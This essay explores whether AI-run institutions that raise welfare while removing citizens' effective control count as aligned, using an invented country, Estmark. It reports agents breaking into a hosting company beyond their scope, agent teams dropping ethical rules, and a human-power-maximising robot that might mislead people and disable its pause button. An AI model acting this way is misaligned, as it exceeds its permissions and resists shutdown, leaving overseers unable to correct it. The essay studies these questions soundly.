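# When people live better but can no longer steer: does rising welfare under AI-run institutions count as alignment?

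## What is the scenario, and why does it divide definitions of misalignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend, or to act in keeping with what people value. Misalignment is the failure to achieve this. In the failures that researchers worry about most, people come to harm and cannot stop the system that harms them. In the scenario considered here, AI systems come to run a country's economy, its state and much of its culture over some decades. People live longer, richer and more contented lives, but they lose the ability to change what their institutions do. This is a success under some definitions of alignment and a failure under others.

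### One system, and many

For a single AI system, alignment is a fairly simple question of whether the system pursues what its makers or users intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes misalignment as a deviation of a system's behaviour or objectives from what humans intend, and takes an example from the summer of 2026. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on their own) belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope", and then that its peers were doing it and they should continue.

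The word "intend" can refer to an instruction, to the wider aim behind it, or to a result that the user would have endorsed on seeing it. Someone who tells a system to cut an office's heating bill probably does not want the heating off in January. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, treat alignment as a relation, so a definition has to specify which thing must match and what it must match. They find three common ways of doing this. Engineers who want a reliable product compare a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. Critics of AI's social effects hold deployed systems, in their real settings, to some outside moral or political standard. Researchers who fear an AI takeover look at what a very capable system is steering the world towards. Progress on one can set back another. For instance, fewer factual errors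 make a language model a better product but also a more competent one, which the takeover researchers may not welcome without extra safeguards.

Großmann also warns that a harmful outcome does not prove that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one can fail to do any. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and everyone at the time had approved. If transformers did great damage decades later, a definition based only on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect. Such a definition also does not specify how long to wait before judging.

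Institutions add a further complication, because often nobody in them holds the goal that the whole achieves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of coffee. People in a rich city can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers, agricultural scientists and baristas do their jobs, mostly for reasons of their own. None of them needs to aim at supplying that city. The economy supplies it anyway, mainly because the customers have money to spend, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. The paper therefore applies "alignment" to economies, states and cultures as well as AI systems, using it to mean the degree to which any of these satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. Judging a whole economy in this sense requires looking at both what it produces and what keeps it producing that.

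Checking each AI agent separately is not enough to show that an institution made up of them is aligned. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks, some set in a consultancy and some in a software firm. The teams met the business goals better but followed their ethical rules less well. In the transcripts, agents with a narrow piece of the problem dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones, which suggests that the division of labour contributed to the problem. The result makes good conduct by a single agent weak evidence of how a team will behave. It does not prove that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned team because, as Großmann points out, neither this study nor others like it established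 that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, concludes that researchers should study the institutions that govern AI agents as a subject in their own right.

### Estmark

The scenario covers twenty years in an invented country, Estmark. At the start it is an ordinary rich democracy. By the end, most of its firms, ministries, banks and broadcasters are AI-run institutions, meaning organisations in which AI systems make most of the consequential decisions. All the figures in the table are invented to make the case specific and are not forecasts.

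| | Start | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 81 years | 90 years |
| Median income (start = 100) | 100 | 200 |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| How often the country follows a policy that voters choose | 70% | 93% |
| How often the country follows a policy that voters reject | 20% | 91% |

Life expectancy, income and life satisfaction are welfare indicators, measured proxies for how well people's lives go for them. The case assumes that nobody has doctored the surveys and that people in Estmark really are doing better.

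At the start, a vote in favour of a policy raised the chance that the country would follow it from 20% to 70%. After twenty years, it raises the chance only from 91% to 93%. Voters who choose a policy now nearly always get it, but they would nearly always have got it even if they had turned it down. The 93% alone could therefore make it seem that democracy had improved.

A country with free elections can end up like this even when every AI system in it does as its operator asks. Suppose that in year seventeen the voters reject a plan to close forty small hospitals and move the patients to regional centres, and the health ministry drops it. But an insurer has asked its AI system to buy the safest care it can for a given price, and the system stops renewing contracts with small hospitals, where death rates are higher. A hospital group has asked its own system to send nurses where they can treat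 the most patients, so the system sends them to the regional centres. A bank's lending system, instructed to avoid bad loans, will not refinance buildings that are losing contracts and staff. Parliament passes a law to protect the hospitals, but the AI system that drafts it correctly avoids conflict with existing rules on patient safety, and under those rules each of the decisions remains valid. Three years later thirty-eight of the forty hospitals have closed, and patients are living longer as a result.

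The official consultation doesn't help objectors either. Großmann observes that submitting hundreds of comments or applications used to take time and money, and that AI can make it quick and cheap enough to overwhelm procedures designed for the number people could submit on their own. Estmark's ministry receives two million submissions about the hospitals, and only another AI system can read them.

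No system in this story disobeyed anyone, and none aimed to close hospitals. If alignment means that a system behaves as its operator intends, every system in Estmark is aligned. No system is trying to seize power either, so a researcher who inspected each one separately for signs of a takeover would find nothing. A fault can appear only when we judge the whole country against some standard, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

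The citizens still have formal control, the legal right to decide. They vote, parliament sits, and ministers sign things. They have lost effective control, the ability to change what an institution does by deciding that it should change. Even if they had looked at the death rates, voted for the closures and got them, they would have lacked effective control, because the hospitals would have closed either way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with a similar split between formal and effective control. Crime falls and services improve, while the politicians nominally in charge rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate, for the drafting, and even for knowing what the law is.

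Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe effective control as a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every component, so a country can delegate a great deal and still have effective control. Popular control in Estmark was already imperfect at the start, when one in five rejected policies went ahead anyway.

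### How a country gets there

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over institutions through many separate acts of delegation. Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea as a contrast to the more familiar fear that AI systems will seize power abruptly. Each act of delegation can be reasonable on its own. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a ministry that keeps its human planners gets slower and worse plans than its neighbours.

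Estmark could also have arrived by handover, in which people deliberately let AI systems they believe to be benevolent direct society. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for handing over most high-stakes decisions once the systems are aligned and well tested. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls turning over governance to AI "a bad idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

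### Two verdicts

On a welfarist definition, AI systems are aligned if and to the extent that they make human lives go well. Estmark is then a success. Its people have gained nine years of life and twice the income, and even the hospital closures count in its favour, because patients who would have died in those hospitals are alive. Control was valuable for what it brought. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on how human and AI values might come to agree, does not defend welfarism, but it makes a distinction that this verdict needs. It treats alignment and control as different issues, and control as only one instrument for securing alignment. The essay *Against Against Handover*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, goes further and compares the state to a service provider. If robots collect the rubbish more safely than people do, we will let them, and its author sees no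 reason to treat legislation differently. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) classify a case very like Estmark as aligned. Their four-box table crosses alignment with control, and under "aligned" they include an AI that nobody can control any longer but that enhances human welfare. They write that humankind would in many ways be "stripped of agency", and they rank this as the best of the bad outcomes.

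A control-based definition counts AI systems as aligned only if people keep effective control over them, so Estmark is a failure whatever the surveys show. Its citizens refused to close the hospitals, but their refusal made no difference, and it would have made none even if they had been right. They live well because the institutions happen to produce good lives. If that changed, they could oppose it only with a vote worth two percentage points. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence over civilisation's direction that people have no realistic way to reverse as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction, even if people remain alive and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues similarly see an enormous loss of human potential in an economy outside human control, even with quality of life no lower than today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards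 ends it chose. However, they define alignment by what people want rather than by control, so their rating of Estmark would depend on how much its citizens want a say, beyond wanting good hospitals.

### Why ordinary failures cannot decide between them

The two kinds of definition give the same result in most cases. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Druzin and colleagues retell, an AI system given the task of making paper clips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paper clips or machines for making them. Everyone dies and nobody can stop the system, so it is misaligned under both definitions. A translation program that works well and that its user can correct or switch off is aligned under both. Someone who had seen only cases like these could use "good for people" and "under people's control" interchangeably without misclassifying any of them.

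Druzin and colleagues make a similar shift in their own article. They define the alignment problem by our intended goals, but the "aligned" column of their table lists AI that promotes human flourishing or enhances human welfare. This shift is usually harmless, since people aim to be better off. It matters in Estmark, where voters intended to keep their hospitals but were better off without them.

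The opposite case, where people keep control of AI systems that sometimes act against their interests, is a weaker test. Control-based definitions treat control as necessary for alignment but need not treat it as sufficient, so both sides can agree that such systems are misaligned. People in control can also correct the systems, which tends to restore welfare alongside control. People in Estmark cannot make such corrections, so the disagreement persists for as long as their lives stay good. The scenario specifies twenty good years. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, so they would not expect the good years to continue indefinitely.

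## What does a welfarist definition say, and does it depend on the theory of welfare?

A welfarist definition rates AI systems only by how well human lives go under them. Welfare, which philosophers usually call well-being, is what is good for a person in itself. Wealth is valuable only as a means, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out. Welfarists also treat control as a means.

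Much of the appeal of a welfarist definition comes from what institutions are for. People set up hospitals, banks and ministries to serve people, and a hospital whose patients recover has hardly failed just because its governors have no say over treatment. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that things are good or bad ultimately because of what they contribute to human life and its quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses his principle to introduce welfarism, the view that well-being is all that ultimately matters.

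The view also poses a problem for its opponents. Suppose that restoring effective control in Estmark would shorten some lives and improve none. Anyone who still wants to restore it is recommending something that harms some people and benefits nobody. They can answer that control does benefit people, but then control is part of welfare, and a welfarist will count it.

They can also deny that only welfare counts. A welfarist definition combines that claim with a theory of what is good for people, but the theory doesn't imply the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to interfere with their lives. Such a person could agree that everyone in Estmark is better off but reject the definition.

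### How control enters the sum

Write $o$ for everything that happens to people, such as their health, income and friendships, and $c$ for their effective control over institutions. If $w_i$ is how well person $i$'s life goes, the simplest welfarist score for a country of $n$ people is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(o, c)$$

Control can affect this score by changing $o$, as when people vote out an incompetent government and the hospitals improve. It can affect the score directly only if the theory of welfare counts control as part of a good life, so that a person's life goes worse without it even when nothing else changes. If the theory leaves control out, then for the same $o$, $w_i$ is the same whatever $c$ is, and a population with no control scores as well as one with full control.

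A welfarist doesn't have to simply add up everyone's welfare. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that a simple sum ignores who gets what, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. In Estmark, such a sum lets longer lives for patients across the country outweigh whatever forty towns lost with their hospitals. A welfarist who dislikes this can give extra weight to people who are badly off, but control would still count only through $w_i$. The score also needs a baseline. Estmark scores higher than it did in the past, but it might score lower than a country that adopted the same medicine and kept its votes effective.

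Philosophers disagree about what belongs in $w_i$, and the verdict on Estmark changes with the answer.

| Theory | What it counts | Verdict on Estmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure minus pain | Approves | People feel better for longer |
| Desire satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Depends on the citizens | Lost control counts only if they want to govern themselves |
| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge and friendship | Depends on the list | It may include autonomy |
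| Capability approach | What people are really able to do and be | May condemn | People live well but cannot choose otherwise |

### Hedonism and the experience machine

For a hedonist, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are, and Estmark does well on both. As a rough illustration, if we treat the life satisfaction score as pleasure per year and multiply it by life expectancy, an average life goes from 551 units to 711, a rise of 29%. On this view, losing control makes a life worse only if people feel bad about it, and the score already includes any such feeling.

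John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, whatever their length or intensity. The pleasure of helping to govern one's country may be one of these, but people in Estmark can still have it. They campaign, vote and usually see the policy they chose go through, so they can enjoy the feeling of having governed even if they haven't.

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, raises this problem in an extreme form. The machine gives its users any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and they don't remember plugging in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces Nozick's 1989 version, in which friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines and the choice is for life. If pleasure were all that mattered for our own good, we should plug in. Most people say they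 wouldn't, and many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality must be good for us in itself.

The main reply is that people may prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, telling people that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When the life outside was about as pleasant but quite unlike the one they knew, 59% chose to stay. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this reply and adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

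Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. Another group decided for a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his time in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there, and 55% chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

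Status quo bias accounts for only part of the shift of about 40 points. Evening out Boris's past produced about 12 points, and choosing for a stranger produced another 12. The remaining 16 came from removing other distractions, such as worries that the machine might break. Basil Smith pointed out a further weakness in De Brigard's result. People who left De Brigard's machine would also leave their friends behind, and being reluctant to do that is not a bias. So the reply weakens Nozick's argument but does not show that pleasure is all that matters.

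A change Weijers made to his wording is more relevant to Estmark. In a 2011 version, Boris still made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60%) thought he should connect. In the later version, Boris only felt as if he made them, and 55% thought he should connect. Chance could easily produce that difference between two groups of students, so the comparison is at most a hint that they cared little whether the choices were real.

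Estmark's hospitals really heal people, so life there is unlike life in the experience machine. It is closer to taking a hypothetical pill that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about, which would make them feel wonderful but leave their view of the world intact. Replacing the machine with the pill raised the share who chose pleasure from 29% to 53%.

Roger Crisp and Eden Lin avoid status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and the other in a machine. The equivalent here is to compare two Estmarks with identical experiences, one in which votes change what happens and one in which they don't. A hedonist has to rate them equally. Most readers would probably prefer the first, but they give up nothing by choosing it, and anyone less than certain of hedonism has reason to do so. The preference therefore doesn't show how many years of life real control would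 be worth. A hedonist can also explain the preference away. People who care about reality for its own sake usually get more pleasure out of life, and for most of history the same may have been true of people who cared about control.

### Desires, and what happens when they shrink

On a desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want, and merely believing they have got it is not enough. A citizen who wants to help govern Estmark does not get what she wants from an election that makes no difference, however much she enjoys it.

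Perhaps most citizens only want good policies and don't mind who brings them about. Even then, Estmark does not automatically serve them better. It follows the voters' choices more often than it used to, but it now drops only 9% of the policies they reject, down from 80%. If voters approve a share $p$ of the policies put to them, the share of decisions that go their way is

$$0.70p + 0.80(1-p) \text{ at the start, and } 0.93p + 0.09(1-p) \text{ after twenty years.}$$

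The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.76. Voters therefore get their way more often than before only if they approve of more than about three quarters of the policies put to them. Approval might be that high because the AI systems propose better policies or because voters have stopped objecting.

If citizens want a say as well as good policies, the verdict depends on how strongly they want it compared with nine more years of life. Experiments on what people will pay to keep control give some idea of this. The verdict also depends on which desires count. Derek Parfit imagined a free, addictive drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. If we simply add up satisfied desires, taking the drug improves a life. Estmark's AI-run broadcasters could raise the national total in the same way, by encouraging desires that the economy can easily satisfy.

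Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second idea with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. Someone born in Estmark after the change is in a similar position when it comes to governing a country, and might want a say if they understood what it was like. On a desire theory, though, people benefit only when their actual desires are satisfied, so giving this person a say they don't yet want would do them no good.

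Sen describes a related problem, adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot expect to get. His examples are beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who "come to terms with their respective predicaments", so that their reported happiness hides how badly they live. Suppose a woman in Estmark has ten wants, of which six are satisfied. Three of the other four are about having a say in public decisions. If she gives up those three, the share of her wants that are satisfied rises from 60% to 86%, although she has gained nothing.

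Estmark is a harder case than Sen's, however. An outsider can see a beggar's deprivation by looking at food, health or housing, but in Estmark would find long lives and high incomes. Saying that Estmark's people have adapted to a loss assumes that control was worth wanting. People also give up wants for good reasons, as when a sixty-year-old stops hoping to play professional football. It would help to know whether people wish to govern again when they have a real chance to.

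### Lists and capabilities

According to objective list theories, some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Some philosophers add autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If autonomy is on the list, Estmark's people could be worse off in one respect even if none of them minded.

It is less clear that they have lost autonomy in this sense. They choose their work, partners and religion, probably from a wider range than before, but they cannot change the institutions around them. A list theorist who wants to condemn Estmark needs an entry for collective self-government, or an argument that people don't live their own lives if they have no part in setting the conditions they live under. Even then, the theorist has to decide how much this weighs against nine more years of everything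 else on the list.

Critics call these theories elitist because they can imply that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Hybrid theories avoid this implication by counting the goods on the list as benefits only when people want or enjoy them. This keeps experts from overruling contented people about what is good for them, but it also means that a contented citizen with no interest in governing loses nothing in Estmark.

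The capability approach, which Sen began and Martha Nussbaum developed, gives stronger grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) distinguishes functionings, which are what people actually are and do, from capabilities, which are what they could be and do if they chose. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Sen uses "welfarism" for the view that only people's subjective states count, and he rejects it. His approach still fits the broader welfarist definition used here because it too describes how well people's lives go.

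Capabilities are real freedoms. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no way to get there. In Estmark the polling station may be round the corner, but the result of the vote makes almost no difference. Estmark's people have good hospitals, but little freedom to choose anything different.

Sen's view gives a defender of Estmark some support, because he doesn't measure freedom by the number of options. Wiping out malaria removes the option of living in a malarial area and still makes people freer, because the lives open to them are better. Closing dangerous hospitals may be similar. But Sen also thinks philosophers have no authority to decide which functionings matter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he leaves this to the people concerned, through public reasoning and democratic decisions.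 If Estmark's institutions followed those decisions, its people would have recovered some effective control. As things are, the institutions would go on as before whatever the people decided, so Sen's method for judging whether lives there go well would no longer have any practical effect.

Nussbaum instead lists central capabilities and wants constitutions to guarantee each of them up to a threshold. If real political influence is on the list, longer lives and higher incomes cannot make up for people having too little of it to meet the threshold.

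### What the indicators can hide

Estmark's welfare indicators are only proxies for welfare. Many psychologists who study happiness ask people how satisfied they are, and assume that a person's life goes well if they are content. Martin Seligman has proposed a broader set of criteria: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Estmark could do well on all five, because none requires that people be able to change an institution.

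Honest surveys don't solve the problem. Sen notes that very sick people may say, and believe, that their health is fine. Average life satisfaction in Estmark rose by 1.1 points. Better health and more money might account for all of that rise, or for only 0.6 points, with the other 0.5 coming from people no longer minding that they have no say. The published figures would be identical in both cases. A hedonist wouldn't worry about the difference, because on that view contentment is good whatever its source. But if the theory of welfare also lists self-government as a good, the second case includes a loss that the figures don't show. Asking the same people every few years which decisions they want a part in would help distinguish the two cases, whereas a single survey at the end would not.

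### Putting agency inside flourishing

Some AI researchers have tried to define alignment by human flourishing without giving anyone the authority to impose it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that stay safe and cooperative while actively supporting flourishing in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". "Polycentric" means that many legitimate bodies share oversight. "User-authored" means that people decide for themselves what a good life is and what the systems should aim at.

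Laukkonen and colleagues draw on hedonist, desire, list and virtue-based theories without choosing among them. They rely instead on a distinction between guidance that people have consented to and goals that somebody else sets for them. A patient goes to a doctor for better judgement than her own but keeps the final choice, and they want AI systems to work the same way. They expect any central attempt to define the good life to end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

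If user authorship is one part of flourishing among others, then control has a place in $w_i$, which answers the objection that welfarists ignore it. But enough health and income could still outweigh a loss of control, so Estmark might count as aligned. The paper mostly treats authorship as a requirement for alignment, calling it essential that users and communities keep the capacity to decide which goals a system pursues. On that reading, Estmark is not aligned however well its people live. The objection then succeeds, because welfare alone is not enough, and positive alignment belongs with the definitions that require both welfare and control.

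The measures that Laukkonen and colleagues propose might not detect the failure. As early signs of flourishing, they would use changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. Over longer periods, they would track people's actual autonomy, skills and resilience. In Estmark, people's sense of autonomy could be high because nearly every policy that voters choose is adopted. The longer studies would do better, provided they tested whether people could change an institution, not just manage their own affairs.

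Letting users author their AI's values also falls short of giving them effective control over a country. The paper imagines parents buying a set of values for their children's AI tutor, and communities adapting models to their own norms and leaving arrangements they dislike. Every household in Estmark could have an assistant set up exactly as it wanted and still be unable to keep a hospital open, because the systems that closed the hospitals belonged to other institutions. A town can leave an AI model it dislikes much more easily than it can leave the health system. Laukkonen and colleagues also want to reform elections, legislatures and city councils, but they leave open who has standing to define flourishing when individuals, communities, companies and governments disagree.

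## What does a control-based definition say, and how could control be measured?

Defining alignment by effective control leaves open who must have that control, what they must be able to change, and how quickly. Researchers have proposed several tests that answer these questions differently, and Estmark passes some of them.

### Trying, responding and revising

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a narrow definition of intent alignment, as the property that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do". A system that buys its owner apples because it wrongly believes she wants them is still aligned in this sense. Intent alignment usually brings control with it, because most owners want to be able to correct a system, and one that is trying to do what they want will let them. But the definition itself does not require that the owner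 be able to change anything.

Intent alignment is also hard to apply to a whole institution. It requires a principal, meaning the person or group whose wishes count, and something that is trying to satisfy those wishes. A national health system has millions of principals who disagree, and it may not be trying to do anything, like the economy that keeps a city supplied with coffee. Each of Estmark's systems meets the definition when considered individually.

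A second version, meaningful human control, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that nobody would be responsible for what a machine did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that an outcome always be traceable to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. They also explore what these conditions would mean for non-military systems such as self-driving cars.

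These conditions suit organisations better, since a chain of design and operation can include many people. But Estmark's systems can meet both. The insurer's system responds to its managers' concern for safety and to the death rates. An investigator could trace each lapsed contract to the manager who asked for the safest care, but would find nobody who decided that the country should lose its small hospitals. Tracking also requires only that a system respond to people's reasons, even if it overrides their decisions. Estmark's systems did this when they responded to the voters' concern for patients' lives but overrode their decision.

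The control-based definition that Sienicki and Sienicki use fits whole institutions best. It requires that people be able to revise what institutions aim at, and Estmark does not meet that requirement. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human agency as a number between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence), but they describe this as conceptual shorthand and give no way to calculate it.

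### A simple measure

One way to put a number on control is to compare what happens when people choose a policy with what happens when they reject it:

$$c = P(\text{followed} \mid \text{chosen}) - P(\text{followed} \mid \text{rejected})$$

If an institution does whatever people decide, $c$ is 1. If their decision makes no difference, $c$ is 0, and if the institution tends to do the opposite, $c$ is negative. For Estmark, $c$ is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 at the start and 0.93 − 0.91 = 0.02 after twenty years.

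Voters can get 93% of the policies they choose and still have almost no control, because the country also adopts nearly as large a share of the policies they reject. If Estmark's people choose half of the policies and reject the other half, the country does what they decided 51% of the time, down from 75% at the start and close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The two probabilities have to describe what would happen if people decided differently, and we may not be able to learn that from a record of past votes. Suppose ministries carry out 95% of easy policies and 15% of hard ones whatever the voters say, and half of all policies are easy. Voters approve 80% of the easy policies and 20% of the hard ones. Then 79% of approved policies go ahead, compared with 31% of rejected ones. The difference is 0.48, almost the same as Estmark's at the start, even though the votes had no effect.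 A test on a real institution would therefore need cases that differ only in what people decided.

An average over all policies can also mislead. A value of 0.02 could mean that votes slightly affect every question, or that they settle one question in fifty and none of the others. The second situation would be much better for voters if that one question were whether to replace the AI systems, but of little use if it were the colour of the park benches.

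### How long it takes and what it costs

The answer also depends on when we look. A month after Estmark's voters rejected the hospital closures, the vote seemed to have worked, but three years later it had made almost no difference. A decision can also seem to have failed at first, if an institution resists it for several years and then carries it out.

People can sometimes get their way by spending more, for example on a campaign, a rival insurer, or training doctors to work without AI systems. A fuller measure would be $c(t, k)$, the same difference between probabilities after a time $t$, when people are prepared to accept losses of up to $k$ to get their way. These losses should include the harm caused by switching, such as longer waiting lists or shorter lives, as well as the money spent. Suppose that Estmark could raise $c$ from 0.02 back to 0.50 within five years by giving up 2% of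 its income. Its people would then have a good deal of control in reserve, even if they never used it. If they had to give up half their income and most of the nine extra years of life, they would have no practical way to regain that control.

That price can rise even if the value of $c$ at no cost stays the same. In year five, Estmark may still have planners who remember how to run a health service without AI systems. By year twenty, most of them have retired. The value of $c$ at no cost could be 0.02 in both years, but by year twenty the country would have lost the ability to take back control.

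Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoring it. They separate low influence today from the chance of regaining it later, and neither is enough to prove that the loss is permanent. In terms of $c(t, k)$, influence is permanently lost when no realistic amount of time or money would raise it. Estmark's 0.02 therefore establishes the loss of influence but not its permanence. To establish permanence, someone would have to explain why every route back had closed, not just show that nobody had yet taken one.

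### Power in bits

Researchers who study artificial agents have developed more general measures that aren't limited to yes-or-no votes. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin and co-authors introduced in 2005 to capture "how much control or influence" an agent has, in a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. In its simplest form it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is how much $S$ reveals about $A$. The maximum runs over all the ways $p(a)$ in which the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on the influence available to the agent and not on how much it uses. If every action leads to the same next state, *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes, empowerment is zero. It also requires that the agent can perceive its effects,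 as *Empowerment* (2013) explains, so a change that voters could never observe would not count.

Suppose someone hears only whether Estmark followed a policy and tries to work out how people voted on it. If institutions always obeyed the vote, they could tell with certainty, and empowerment would be 1 bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In Estmark, empowerment is about 0.19 bits at the start and 0.001 bits after twenty years. It falls much more steeply than $c$ because, when influence is weak, it shrinks roughly with the square of the difference between the two probabilities.

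Empowerment doesn't depend on whether people want any of the things they can influence, so maximising it can leave them unable to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three turns. One robot gives her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, and blocks the goals. Each turn she can flip one switch or try for a goal and fail, so there are eight possible results per turn and 512 over three turns, or 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any of the four goals. She can reach one goal on any of the three turns, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot built to maximise her empowerment would therefore give her the useless switches.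 Similarly, Estmark's citizens could have thousands of settings to adjust on their personal assistants but no way to keep a hospital open.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, begin with goals instead. For every goal $g$ that a person might have, they estimate the chance $v(g)$ that she would reach it if she tried, allowing for human error. Her power is then

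$$\log_2 \sum_g v(g)^2$$

which is roughly the number of goals she can reach, expressed in bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable ones. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, and so has half a chance at each of four outcomes, has 0 bits.

In Estmark, the two goals are for a policy to go ahead and for it to be dropped. At the start, people who pursue these goals succeed with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, so their power is $\log_2(0.49 + 0.64)$, or 0.18 bits. After twenty years, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.09, and their power has fallen to −0.20 bits.

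| Measure, for one vote | Start | After twenty years | If votes always decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen policies followed | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| Simple control, $c$ | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0.19 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, in bits | 0.18 | −0.20 | 1 |

The last row needs careful interpretation because this measure combines control with predictability. If Estmark followed every policy regardless of what people decided, their measured power would rise to exactly 0 bits, although they would have even less control than they do now.

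A bigger problem is which goals to include. Suppose we add a hundred personal goals, such as learning to sail or living near the grandchildren, and Estmark's better health and higher incomes raise the chance of reaching each one from 0.5 to 0.8. With the two voting goals still included, a citizen's power rises from 4.7 to 6.0 bits, even though her vote loses nearly all its effect. Measured this way, "human power" would support the welfarist verdict. This fits the measure's origins, since Heitzig and Potham (2026) say in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that Sen's capability approach inspired it. They also mention measuring a group's collective power to reach collective goals, which is closer to what a control-based definition needs.

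Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase human power, not only report it. In a small test of the 2025 version, a robot shared a grid of squares with a simulated person stuck behind a locked door. The robot wasn't given the person's destination. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis also predicts behaviour that supporters of human control would dislike. A robot doing research could end up with more power than the people it informs, because only the robot can use some of its findings. It might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It would generally prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help, and it might disable its pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether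 such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall. But if a system refuses to be switched off because it judges that people can do more with it running, the result is very close to the situation in Estmark.

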